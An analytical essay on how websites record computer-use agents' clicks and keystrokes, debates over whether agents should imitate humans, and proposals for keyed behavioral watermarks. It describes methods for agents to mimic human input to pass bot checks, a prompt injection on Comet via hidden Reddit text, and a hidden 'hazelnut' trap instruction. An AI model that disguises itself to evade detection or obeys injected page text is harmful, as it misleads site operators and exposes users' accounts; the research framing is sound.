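# Should AI Agents Look Like Humans or Machines to the Websites They Use?

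## What a website records when an agent visits

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks for a user by clicking, scrolling and typing in a browser or on a desktop. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet are commercial examples, and Browser Use and Skyvern are open-source ones. Such an agent can book a flight, fill a shopping cart or post a reply in a forum on the same web pages that people use.

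A website's pages can run scripts that record how each visitor moves the pointer, clicks, scrolls and types, and when each event happens. This record is called behavioral telemetry, and website operators use it to tell people from automated programs. Agents produce telemetry too, and their developers have considerable control over what it looks like. Developers could make it resemble a person's, add a deliberate sign that the visitor is a machine, or leave it alone and have the agent identify itself in some other way. The effect of each option depends on where the record comes from.

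### The agent loop

The large language model inside an agent receives text and images and produces only text. Some of that text is a request for an action, such as a left click at a given point on the screen. A separate program, the harness, turns the request into input for a real browser and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, in the developer documentation for Claude, calls this cycle the "agent loop".

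The harness first sends the model the user's task and a menu of actions. Anthropic's menu has 17 entries, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a pair of coordinates, typing a string, turning the scroll wheel, moving the cursor without clicking, and waiting. The model replies with one action request or a short batch, such as clicking the search box, typing a query, and taking a screenshot. The harness performs the batch in order, stopping if a step fails, and sends back the new screenshot. The model then chooses again. The loop ends when the model replies with ordinary text instead of an action request.

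OpenAI offers a shorter list of nine actions and divides the work between the model and the harness in the same way. In an example that connects a model to a hosted desktop from Daytona, OpenAI notes that "the model never talks to Daytona directly." OpenAI recommends a looser arrangement for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes a short program and the harness runs it. One program can include many clicks, with loops and conditions between them.

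Agents also differ in how they take in a page. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sort them by what the model receives:

- Vision-based agents work from screenshots and act at screen coordinates. The computer-use versions of Claude and Google's Gemini belong here.
- DOM-based agents read the page's code, in the structured form (the Document Object Model) that a browser builds from it. Browser Use is one.
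- Accessibility-tree agents read a compact outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and text boxes, which browsers compile for screen readers and similar software. Microsoft's AutoGen has a web-surfing agent of this type.

Many agents combine screenshots with reading the page's code. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can read the accessibility tree, where every element has a tag, and request a click on an element by its tag. It uses screenshots and coordinates when the tree has nothing useful, such as when the page draws an interface as a picture. The method affects what the website records. A screenshot agent has to scroll to find a button below the visible part of the page. An agent that reads the code may have the button in its input from the start and go straight to it.

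### What a page can log

Browsers announce user input to the page as "events". Under W3C's *UI Events*, a standard from the body that maintains many of the web's specifications, a browser must dispatch each event when the conditions for it obtain. Any script on the page can listen. These are the events that matter most here:

| Event | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| mousemove | The pointer changes position |
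| mousedown, mouseup | A mouse button goes down, then comes up |
| wheel, scroll | The wheel turns; the page changes position |
| keydown, keyup | A key goes down, then comes up |
| paste | Text arrives from the clipboard |
| input | The value of a field changes, normally once per typed character |
| change | The new value of a field is final; for a text box, when the visitor leaves the box |

Kang and colleagues built a small logger that records the time of each event and the page element involved. It records the pointer's position at most once every 16 milliseconds, or up to about sixty times per second of movement. It holds the events in memory and sends them to the server when the visitor leaves the page or hides the tab, or when 5,000 events have accumulated.

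Raw events become useful once someone turns them into statistics. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) computed 50 behavioral features from the events they recorded, such as the median time a key stays down and how sharply the pointer's path curves. They also collected 418 non-behavioral features that make up the browser fingerprint, the set of technical attributes a browser reveals, such as screen size and installed fonts.

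Capturing a screenshot or reading the accessibility tree triggers none of the events in the table above. The log therefore records an agent's actions and the time between them, but not the agent's observations of the page during that time.

### A name and a button

OpenAI's guide for developers includes a short practice task in which a user asks for a visitor badge for Mira. The page has a box for a name and a button labeled "Create badge". The model reads the page and sends the harness two requests, first to type "Mira" into the box and then to click the button. The harness carries them out with fill() and click(), commands from Playwright, Microsoft's library for controlling browsers from code.

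According to Playwright's *Actions*, the fill() command selects the field and triggers an input event with the entered text. No key goes down. A screenshot agent with one of OpenAI's sample desktop harnesses would do the job differently: it would move the pointer to the box in one step, click, and send the letters as real keystrokes with a programmed delay of zero. Had a logging script been running on the page, the three visits would have looked roughly like this:

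| Step | A person | Agent using fill() and click() | Agent using screenshots and keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the name box | Dozens of mousemove events, then mousedown and mouseup | No pointer events | One mousemove, then mousedown and mouseup |
| Enter "Mira" | keydown, input and keyup for each letter, plus the Shift key | One input event with all four letters | keydown, input and keyup for each letter, almost no time between them |
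| Reach the button | Dozens of mousemove events | One mousemove, at the button | One mousemove, at the button |
| Press it | mousedown, change (the name box is now final), mouseup | The same, with no programmed delay between down and up | The same, almost at once |

Wang and colleagues recorded 56 undergraduates typing, who on average held each key for 97 milliseconds and left 120 milliseconds between keys. At that pace the four letters take about three quarters of a second. People often press the next key before releasing the last one, which produces two keydown events in a row. Commercial agents don't always match either pattern in the table. For example, Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movement between clicks for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

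All three visits end with the same badge. Any differences between them in the log come from the model's decisions, the harness, or the browser and the machine it runs on.

### The harness

A request to type "Mira" specifies the text but not the timing of the keystrokes. Whoever writes the harness decides such details, often by accepting a default. In Playwright, a pointer move sends a single mousemove event at the destination unless the programmer asks for intermediate steps, and the default time between pressing and releasing a key is zero. The library also offers an optional delay between key presses "to simulate real user behavior", a feature for people who test their own websites.

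Wang and colleagues read the source code of the two open-source agents in their study and traced some odd-looking telemetry to design choices. When entering a long text, Skyvern's harness inserts all but the last 20 characters at once, then types those 20 one by one, 10 milliseconds apart. Browser Use clears a text field before filling it, which produces an extra change event every time. The commercial agents' code is closed, but their behavior is visible from outside. ChatGPT Agent pastes text with a keyboard shortcut, and Claude for Chrome by default triggers only a change event when it fills a text field.

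### The browser and the machine

Browser Use's code calls for 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page logged gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. Wang and colleagues suspect the discrepancy comes from the part of the browser that draws the page, which can delay events while it is busy and then release them in a burst. So even when the harness specifies exact timings, the site may record different ones.

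A website can also record the browser's fingerprint. On the same Mac, Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas browser produced identical fingerprints, because the fingerprints described the same computer. Network traces provide further information, such as the order in which an agent's browser lists its preferred encryption methods. Kang and colleagues found that this order splits their six agents into two groups, and they think this reflects the host machine's processor more than the agent software.

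The layers can contradict one another. ChatGPT Agent sometimes ran in a browser that reported that it was running on a Mac, but it pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

### The model's decisions

The remaining signals are which actions an agent chooses, their order and the delay before each. Kang and colleagues built a page on which a button appears only while the pointer hovers over a panel. Of six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. The last page on their test site's route had a delayed pop-up, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped that page in all 30 trials. The researchers' explanation is that these four agents list the pages before they start and are most likely to drop the last one.

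The timing of an agent's actions depends on both the model and the system running it. ChatGPT's visits consisted of short bursts of activity separated by long pauses, which probably include time the model spent reasoning. The pauses also depend on the speed of the model's servers and the number of actions the harness accepts per batch.

The model also chooses how to enter text. Anthropic's browser menu has one action that sets a field's value directly and another that types text, and these produce different events. In Wang and colleagues' forum task, the prompt told every agent to type its reply and not to paste it. Only Claude changed its method, switching from filling fields by change event to using real keystrokes.

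### What training can change

Training changes the model, so it can affect decisions such as which link to follow, whether to scroll through a page before answering, and whether to wait. It has no effect on fonts or encryption settings. It also has little effect on the details of typing and pointer movement, because the actions usually available to a model don't let it set the delay between two keystrokes. A model could in principle trace a curved pointer path by requesting a great many small cursor moves, but an engineer can produce the same curve with a few lines of code in the harness, without changing the model.

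A model that writes its own Playwright script also sets the delay between keystrokes and the number of steps in a pointer movement, so training can affect timing down to the millisecond. As more agents work this way, it gets harder to separate what the model controls from what the harness controls.

### Why sites sort their visitors

Website operators had reasons to tell people from programs long before language models. Criminals use automated programs to try stolen passwords in bulk, resellers use them to buy up scarce goods, and scrapers copy whole sites. Wang and colleagues add other reasons. A publisher may want to admit search engines but refuse companies that collect training data, or to charge for automated visits, as the web-security company Cloudflare lets its customers do with "pay per crawl". Heavy automated traffic also uses server capacity and inflates audience figures when visits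 by agents are counted as readers. According to Cloudflare, AI bots of all kinds, not just computer-use agents, made up 8.7% of the traffic for web pages in 2025.

These purposes require different information. Audience measurement needs only a count of visitors who are not people, while billing requires knowing whom to invoice. A fraud team needs to know a visitor's intent. Distinguishing humans from machines helps less with that than it used to, because the same agent software can carry out legitimate tasks or test stolen passwords.

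### Four policies for developers

A developer of agents can respond to all this in four ways.

1. Imitate people. The developer shapes the agent's input to resemble a person's movements and timing, through the harness, through training or both.
2. Leave behavior as it falls. The agent clicks and types in whatever way gets the task done, and the telemetry looks however it looks.
3. Add a deliberate signature. The developer builds a pattern into the behavior so that others can recognize the agent by it. The pattern may be obvious, or it may be a behavioral watermark, a statistical bias in the agent's choices that only the holder of a key can detect.
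4. Declare identity by other means. The agent gives its name in the headers of its web requests, comes from a published range of addresses, or signs its requests cryptographically.

The second and third policies, leaving an agent undisguised and deliberately marking it, are separate, although the agent looks like a machine under both. Browser Use shows the difference. On the flight-booking form in Wang and colleagues' study, it produced about twice as many change events as the other agents, which makes it easy to identify. But the extra events are a by-product of how its programmers chose to clear a text box. They could remove them tomorrow by tidying the code, without breaking a promise to anyone, and a site that relied on them would have to notice the change and find another mark. A developer who adds a deliberate signature undertakes to keep the pattern stable between versions and to give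 somebody the means of reading it. An argument against imitation is therefore not yet an argument for marking, because a developer can refuse to disguise an agent without committing to any particular pattern of clicks.

An agent can also combine the policies, because how its input looks is separate from whether it announces itself. It could move the pointer like a person and sign every request. It could also carry a watermark, such as a bias in which of two equivalent links it follows, while still moving and typing like a person. For a website, the worrying combination is human-like input with no declaration of any kind.

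Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the seven agents they tested, as shipped, actively evade detection. The agents mostly do nothing to shape how their behavior looks to websites, and only some identify themselves as agents. Meta's agent Manus is listed in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots. It was also the only one of the seven that could not finish its tasks when the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots.

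## The case for agents that behave like their users

The case for human-like agents starts from results like the one for Manus, which lost access even though it was openly listed as a bot. When a person asks an agent to buy socks, the purchase is the person's decision, so a shop that would serve the person should also serve the agent. If the shop turns away any software it recognizes, the argument goes, the agent should not be recognizable as software.

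### The user's stand-in

Perplexity has argued the first half of that case in public and in court. Its browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can search Amazon and fill a cart. In August 2025 Amazon told Perplexity that AI agents must act transparently in its store, and in November it sued. Perplexity replied in a blog post, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity wrote that such an assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only at the user's request, which makes it different from a crawler or a scraper. It accused Amazon of denying "your right to hire labor".

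The comparison with hired help also supports an egalitarian argument. Executives have long had people to do their clerical chores, but most people can't afford that help. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, suggests that getting the same help for $100 a month would improve many people's lives.

Perplexity's appeal brief of April 2026 also argues on technical grounds that Perplexity does not access Amazon when someone uses Comet there, any more than Apple does when someone uses Safari. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) describes the argument in detail. The user switches the Assistant on, and it sends a screenshot or a copy of the page's code to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the browser carries out on the user's own computer. Amazon's expert accepted that Perplexity's machines make no direct requests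 to Amazon. The user also logs in by hand and has to approve purchases separately.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, sided with Perplexity, as did Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two others. Their joint brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), argues that "Perplexity does not 'access' Amazon; Amazon users do." The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a separate brief out of concern for journalists and researchers who use similar tools. In August 2026, a federal appeals court agreed that it is the user who accesses Amazon's site, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

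The argument's scope depends on how closely the agent follows its user. Educated Guesswork, which firmly sides with users, notes that the company behind an agentic browser could bypass the model and send its own commands through the user's machine. The shop would still see traffic from the same customer's computer. Perplexity's earlier Buy with Pro feature placed Amazon orders through Prime accounts that Perplexity itself managed, so the principle that an agent has "the same permissions you have" would not have covered those orders.

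### Platforms that sell attention

The second argument is that platforms have a commercial reason to refuse agents that identify themselves, even when users have given them permission. Amazon's advertising business is worth $68.6 billion, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* (2026), and it depends on shoppers seeing ads while they browse. An agent can ignore the sponsored results and rank products by what its user asked for.

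The dispute over identification was about the user-agent string, a line in each web request that names the browser. Comet sends much the same string as Chrome. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. In its brief, Perplexity says Amazon wanted the change to force customers back to the ads, and it cites Amazon's complaint that advertisers don't pay to reach "automated agents".

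That account of Amazon's motives comes from an opponent, but Amazon's own statement supports part of it. Amazon said it had "repeatedly requested that Perplexity remove Amazon from the Comet experience" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). So if Comet had identified itself, it would have done so to a shop that had asked it to leave. Amazon does not object to agents in general. Its own Buy for Me tool makes purchases on other retailers' websites, often without the retailers' knowledge, according to Perplexity's brief.

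McSherry and colleagues place the case in a longer history. Southwest Airlines, Craigslist and Ryanair went to court over tools that gathered their listings or fares, and in 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of a small browser that changed how Facebook's pages looked. *Turing Test on Screen* concludes that agents must become human-like to keep their access.

### The Doubao phone

The fullest test of the second argument so far comes from China. On December 1, 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a prototype phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in, which read the screen and simulated taps. In a demonstration described in Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), the assistant compared prices across rival shopping apps and booked restaurants.

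Within days, WeChat was logging owners out when they had the assistant run the app, with a warning about an abnormal login environment (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*). A later commentary, 银杏科技's *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (2026), counts restrictions in 8 of 23 leading apps. Five would not let the phone's owner log in, and three allowed the owner but not the assistant. ByteDance limited what the assistant could do in banking apps, competitive games and reward schemes, but asked the industry not to deny users their right to use AI. China Daily (2025) also quoted Liu Xiaochun, a law professor who considers an agent with the user's explicit authorization a lawful expression of the user's intent, provided that it follows the rules on personal data.

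Chinese observers disagreed about the apps' motives. Sacks (2026) reports in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's, which created a risk of fraud. Defenders of the phone saw the dispute as a fight over traffic. Sang Jitao, a professor in Beijing, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Both explanations can be true. In SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI phone hit a wall*, the computer scientist Pradeep Varakantham expects agents to hurt apps' ad revenue by reducing the time people spend in them, and he worries about who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

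In September 2026 ByteDance tried again, this time asking permission. Its new Screen Automation Execution Protocol lets an app allow or refuse the assistant by page and by type of action. For the first 30 days the assistant stayed out of every app that had not agreed. *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that after this period ByteDance treats silence as consent and opens apps to the assistant gradually, according to risk. When the 30 days ended, 151 apps had refused. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counts 65 from Tencent's circle, including WeChat, and 23 from Alibaba's.

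This is good evidence that an agent that asks first can lose the apps its users care about most. It is weaker evidence about advertising. The list doesn't include reasons, and it covers banks and all three big telecom operators, which don't depend on ads, as well as the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao. Owners can still use all 151 apps by hand. They lose the right to delegate that use to an agent, so the second argument depends on first showing that a user's right of access extends to an agent acting for them.

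Better imitation of human users might not have prevented the phone's problems with apps, either. WeChat's warning was about the login environment and did not mention tapping. In late September 2026, the game Honor of Kings logged out owners of the new phone, although ByteDance's team said the assistant had not operated any of Tencent's games. Nobody has confirmed the cause. If the apps were reacting to the phone itself, natural-looking taps would have made no difference.

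### Making a page work and passing a check

A more practical argument for human-like input is that some pages don't work without it. A menu may open only when the pointer hovers over it, and a feed may load more items only when the visitor scrolls. Agents failed on Kang and colleagues' hover page because they didn't produce an event the page required, not because the page blocked them, so a developer who adds that event is fixing a bug.

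But web pages need very little humanlike behavior to work. Playwright's documentation, for example, recommends typing letter by letter only where a page has special keyboard handling, and even there the rhythm of the typing rarely matters.

| Task | What the page needs | What only a detector would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open a hover menu | One mousemove over the menu | A curved path that slows near the target |
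| Load more of a feed | A scroll past a certain point | Small, uneven scrolls with pauses for reading |
| Get search suggestions | Key events, and time for the list to load | Keys held for about as long as a person holds them |

One way to separate the columns is to count input as functional if the page would need it even if the site didn't care whether its visitors were humans or machines. Any other input is there to defeat a check.

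Under this test, solving a captcha is not functional, because a site with no interest in sorting visitors would have no captcha. Without the test, a developer could call it functional on the grounds that the page "works" only once the visitor has passed. The user-agent string is harder to classify, because it affects both whether pages work and whether sites can identify the agent. Many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognize, and Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and, much of the time, Brave present themselves as Chrome for this reason. Comet's string gets it working pages in the same way, but it also keeps Amazon from spotting the Assistant.

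The practical argument therefore does not justify input designed to defeat a bot check. An agent can hover wherever a page requires it and still move the cursor in straight lines and sign every request.

The stand-in argument gives less support than it first appears to, because it concerns what the agent may do, and an agent can have its user's permissions without having its user's mannerisms. An assistant who phones a restaurant for the boss can book a table without imitating the boss's voice. Perplexity's legal position that it has no duty to send any particular string supports an agent's right not to announce itself, but doesn't require Comet to move the pointer like a person.

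Only the argument about attention directly supports disguising agents as people. If sites recognize agents by their behavior and exclude them, an agent can keep its access by behaving like a person. But anyone can use the same disguise. SerpApi, a scraping service that Google and Reddit are suing, has advertised technology "to mimic human behavior", according to Google's complaint. A site can't tell a customer or an authorized agent from a scraper or a thief if they all behave convincingly like people.

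Auditing websites is one use that requires agents to conceal what they are. McSherry and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation in which software posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime membership and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. They also cite a study in which researchers used browser automation to write to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16 percent less likely to be accepted. A company that could recognize such tests could show the testers something different. McSherry and colleagues use these examples to argue against liability for automated access. The examples also make a decent case for letting auditors pass as people, but they give little support for letting a shopping assistant do the same.

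### The site's interest in knowing

The main objection is that the site is a party to the transaction and has its own reasons to know who is visiting. In a letter before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing Comet's activity by misidentifying it as Chrome. In its complaint, Amazon says it needs agents to identify themselves to protect customers' accounts. It also compares Comet to a food-delivery app, which it says has obligations to the restaurants it takes orders for.

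The security worry has some substance. The model inside an agent can mistake text on a web page for instructions from its user, an attack called prompt injection. The browser company Brave demonstrated one on Comet. A user asked for a summary of a Reddit page that contained hidden instructions, and the attacker ended up with the user's Perplexity account and email. China's state broadcaster also notes, in 央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), that nobody has settled who is liable when an authorized agent leaks a user's data. Zheng Senwen, an engineer it interviewed, complains that platforms often confuse authorized agents with cheating software. The obvious remedy is a clearer way to tell the two apart, so his complaint supports the agents less than it seems to.

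Perplexity's supporters reply that a user's choice of browser has never been the site's concern. People already block ads, translate pages and read them with screen readers without asking permission. Educated Guesswork traces this view to a long-standing principle of web design, that the browser is the user's agent and users' needs come first. If a site's terms can require an agent to identify itself, the same reasoning would let a site forbid ad blockers and sue the browser's maker. McSherry and colleagues fear it would also threaten password managers.

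This reply seems right about the advertising interest, since Amazon may show ads but shoppers have never had to look at them. It is less convincing about fraud and error. An ad blocker changes what the user sees, whereas an agent makes some of the decisions, and hidden text that hijacks an agent does nothing to a person with an unusual browser. Educated Guesswork answers that the danger is no worse than that of an ordinary browser flaw, and asks whether Amazon would also sue companies that are slow to fix those flaws. That may be right about the size of the risk, but a bank investigating a strange transfer would still want to know whether the customer or the customer's software made it, and an agent that imitates the customer well makes that harder to find out.

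A bank that recognizes an agent can ask the customer to confirm the transfer, or it can lock the agent out. The case for disguising agents depends on the risk of a lockout, so it is much weaker where sites admit the agents they recognize.

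## The case for a deliberate machine signature in behavior

A bank that wants customers to confirm transfers started by an agent first has to know which transfers those are. Today it can look for accidental traces in the telemetry or rely on the agent to announce itself. A developer could give the bank firmer evidence by deliberately building a machine signature into the agent, which is a stable pattern in how it clicks, types or chooses that people almost never produce.

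### A mark that stays with the behavior

A signature in an agent's pattern of clicks is present wherever the clicks are recorded, even if the request header is missing or altered. A proxy server between the agent and the site can delete or rewrite the header, and an analyst who receives last month's click logs may get no headers at all. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that people can strip identifying metadata from content, but add that people can potentially remove watermarks too.

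The same advantage applies when somebody copies a whole agent and sells it under a new name. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), designed for this case, repeats the owner's mark at widely separated points in the agent's sequence of actions, so that enough copies remain if the thief cuts or replaces part of the sequence.

With a deliberate signature, sites could also stop guessing which visitors are machines. A site that relies on accidental traces, like those that Wang and colleagues measured, has to treat odd behavior as suspicious, even though some people behave oddly too. If agents carried a published or testable mark, the site could look for that mark and ignore odd behavior.

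That benefit depends on nearly every developer taking part. A mark identifies a visitor as an agent, but as long as unmarked agents are common, a site can't assume that a visitor without one is human. A site worried about scrapers would still have to guess about every unmarked visitor.

### Studies that need human answers

Online behavioral research has perhaps the clearest need for a deliberate machine signature. Psychologists and economists recruit participants through platforms such as Prolific to study how they respond. An agent can stand in for a person buying socks, but not for a person taking part in a study, because the agent's answers don't show how that person reasons, no matter who authorized them.

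*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms of this pollution. Some participants use a language model for part of a task, such as translating the instructions or polishing a reply. Others hand the whole study to an agent, which clicks through the consent form and completes the questionnaire. A third group uses no AI but acts differently because they suspect that their partner in an experiment is using it. Models' answers vary less than people's, which can hide differences between individuals and inflate effects.

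The group, most of it based at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, had seen this in its own work. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added several checks:

| Check | Participants who set it off |
|---|---|
| Two captcha checkpoints | 0.2% failed to get past them |
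| A background score for bot-like behavior | 2.7% scored below the researchers' cutoff |
| A white-on-white instruction to mention "hazelnut" | 1.6% mentioned it |
| A record of attempts to copy or paste | 4.7% tried |

The checks mostly caught different people. Of the 16 participants who wrote "hazelnut", only 2 had a low behavior score. Several participants who had passed every check also gave identical nonsensical answers. The researchers list typing speed and mouse movement among the signals worth recording, but warn that more advanced agents can mimic them.

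If agents carried a signature, a researcher could search the logs after the study and drop the marked sessions, without making anyone solve a puzzle. Participants also wouldn't see the check, which matters because Rilla and colleagues worry that conspicuous bot checks make participants think about AI and change how they behave.

But the signature would mainly catch people who hand a survey to a mainstream assistant for convenience. It would not catch a participant who reads a chatbot's answer and retypes it, because the keystrokes are human, and the 45 percent in the pilot may well include many people who did something similar with copy and paste. A participant who runs an agent through dozens of studies for the money would also have good reason to choose one without a signature.

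### Proposals for visible agents

Nobody appears to have proposed that web agents click and type in a deliberately mechanical way so that websites can recognize them. The closest proposal is about voices. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AIs use a ring modulator, the audio effect behind the metallic robot voices of older films. They think labels are not enough because AI speech will turn up in too many forms. They want a mark that a listener can recognize in one second of audio, in any language, without limiting what the system can say.

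They don't expect everyone to comply, but in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *ai voices should sound robotic again* (2025), they predict that most uses will involve "popular voice APIs from major companies". A similar argument would work for computer-use agents if a few large companies supplied most of them. But a person on the telephone can judge only by the voice, whereas a website receives headers, addresses and signatures along with the clicks. The case for putting the mark into the behavior is therefore weaker on the web than on the phone.

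Policy researchers have called for recognizable agents in more general terms. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers and regulators should prioritize visibility, meaning information about what agents do and where. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support agents that output identifiers, so that companies and individuals know when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable.

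*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an identifier as a generalization of watermarks from text, images and audio to everything an agent outputs, including its use of outside services. A developer has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies one particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. Its form depends on the output, so an image could carry a watermark, while a request to a service could carry a simple header.

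*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would hold a unique identifier and facts such as who deploys the instance, which safety certifications it has and which incidents it has caused. This is more information than websites get from a watermark, which normally shows only that an AI produced something, or a captcha, which tests for non-humans without identifying them. The paper suggests letting AI systems skip captchas if they present an ID. It recommends limited experiments, concentrated on high-stakes uses such as payments, and says services should stay open to systems without IDs.

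None of this requires a pattern in the clicks. In their 2025 paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues say it is "likely infeasible to link mouse clicks to agents", and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions. A behavioral watermark is one possible way to do that, since it can only be detected across a group of actions.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time, "so behavior cannot be used as an identity signal". *Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead treats the agent's program file as its identity and uses cryptographic proofs to tie that program to a user. The objection to behavior is sound for recognizing an agent by its natural habits, but not for a keyed watermark, which needs some randomness in the agent's choices and can't be embedded if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation.

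### A public pattern

The simplest signature would be an open convention, like the ring modulator. Developers could agree, for example, that agents leave exactly 200 milliseconds between key presses. A person might type at about that speed, but with an uneven rhythm, so a long run of nearly equal gaps would be good evidence of a machine. Adding the delay might take one line of code in the harness. The main drawback is that agents would type slowly, taking a minute to enter a 300-character forum reply.

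The convention would need to allow for some variation in timing, because the browser can shift the timing before the page logs it. It would also need an equivalent for agents that paste text or fill fields directly, since they press few or no keys.

Anyone could check for a public pattern without permission, but they could also delete it from an open-source harness or copy it into another program. Copying would matter once sites gave marked visitors a privilege, such as exemption from captchas. A public pattern would also show attackers which visitors are agents, a risk that Chan and colleagues raise about IDs as well.

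### A keyed watermark

A behavioral watermark is a pattern in an agent's actions that is hidden from anyone without the key. The idea comes from watermarks for AI-written text, which nudge a model toward a secret set of words. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to actions on a simulated social network.

1. List the acceptable actions. The model considers the situation and gives each action a probability, for example 0.4 for bookmarking a post, 0.3 for tagging it and 0.3 for liking it.
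2. Pick a favored subset. A program combines the secret key with the number of the round and selects some of the actions. The selection looks random to anyone without the key. Suppose that it contains only bookmarking this time.
3. Bias the choice. The program raises the probability of each favored action by a set proportion and rescales the list so that it adds up to one. If the increase is 50 percent, bookmarking goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and rescaling brings it to 0.5. The program then draws an action at random from the new list.
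4. Test the record. Somebody with the key works out the favored subset for every round and counts how often the agent chose from it.

The count means little without an estimate of what chance would produce. Suppose a visitor with no watermark picks a favored action with probability p. Over n choices, the expected number of favored actions is np. If the actual number is k, the test statistic is

z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

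The denominator is the standard deviation, so z measures how far the count lies above chance in standard deviations.

Suppose an agent's favored subset always covers half the options, so that p is 0.5, and the bias makes it choose a favored action 70 percent of the time. In 50 choices it picks about 35 favored actions, compared with 25 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 3.5, so z is about 2.8. In four times as many choices, 200, it picks about 140 favored actions, compared with 100 expected by chance, and z doubles to about 5.7.

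If a site flags every session that scores 2.8 or more, it will flag about 2,300 of every million human sessions by the normal approximation, or about 3,300 by exact coin-toss probabilities for 50 choices. It will also miss about 43 percent of the marked agents, because 35 is only their average and some fall below it. With 200 choices, the site could raise the threshold to 4, flag about 30 human sessions per million and still catch roughly 96 percent of the agents.

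The arithmetic works well for long records, but agents often finish a task in far fewer steps. In two benchmarks used to test watermarks, successful runs without a watermark averaged about 20 decisions for household tasks in a text game and about 7 for tasks with software tools. Collecting even 50 choices would take several such tasks, and a site would have to know that the same agent did them all.

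### Tests of the watermark

In the Agent Guide experiment, agents with six personalities chose among six actions, such as liking, sharing and commenting, for 50 rounds. Each personality ran twice with the watermark and twice without. The watermarked runs scored between 3.96 and 4.81, and no other run scored above 1.41. With the threshold at 2, Huang and colleagues detected every watermarked run and had no false alarms.

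These scores correspond to 39 to 42 favored choices out of 50, or about 80 percent. The paper's minimum bias of 50 percent would raise an even split to only 60 percent, so the bias in the experiment was probably much stronger than the minimum. The threshold is also lenient for a busy website, since under a normal distribution about 23,000 of every million unmarked sessions would exceed it.

A strong bias can make an agent worse at its job. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a biased watermark that multiplied the odds of each favored action by about seven. In ALFWorld, the household text game, success on the standard tasks fell from 89.5 to 78.8 percent, and the number of steps per successful task rose from about 20 to 26. The drop in success was smaller on a second set of household tasks (2.3 percentage points) and on ToolBench, the benchmark with software tools (1.4 points).

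AgentMark avoids the bias by leaving the probabilities alone and controlling the random draw. An ordinary agent that is torn between two actions in effect tosses a coin. AgentMark replaces the toss with a value computed from the secret key, the situation and the next bits of an identification number. Suppose that three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program sorts the draws into three groups:

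- In 20 percent of draws, only the most likely action is available, and the choice carries no information.
- In another 20 percent, the two most likely actions are available with equal chances, and the choice between them carries one bit.
- In the remaining 60 percent, all three are available with equal chances, and the choice carries one or two bits.

Together, these draws reproduce the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 exactly. With the watermark, agents succeeded on 89.3 percent of the standard household tasks, about the same as without it. The watermark carried about 1.2 bits per step on those tasks and about 5 bits per task in ToolBench, so a long identification number has to be pieced together from many tasks. Almost nothing can be encoded when an agent is nearly certain of its next action.

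Both designs also depend on careful logging. Agent Guide selects the favored subset by round number, so if the log loses one entry, the detector compares every later choice with the wrong subset. AgentMark uses an error-correcting code that tolerates missing steps, but the verifier still needs the agent's probabilities and a description of the situation for each remaining step.

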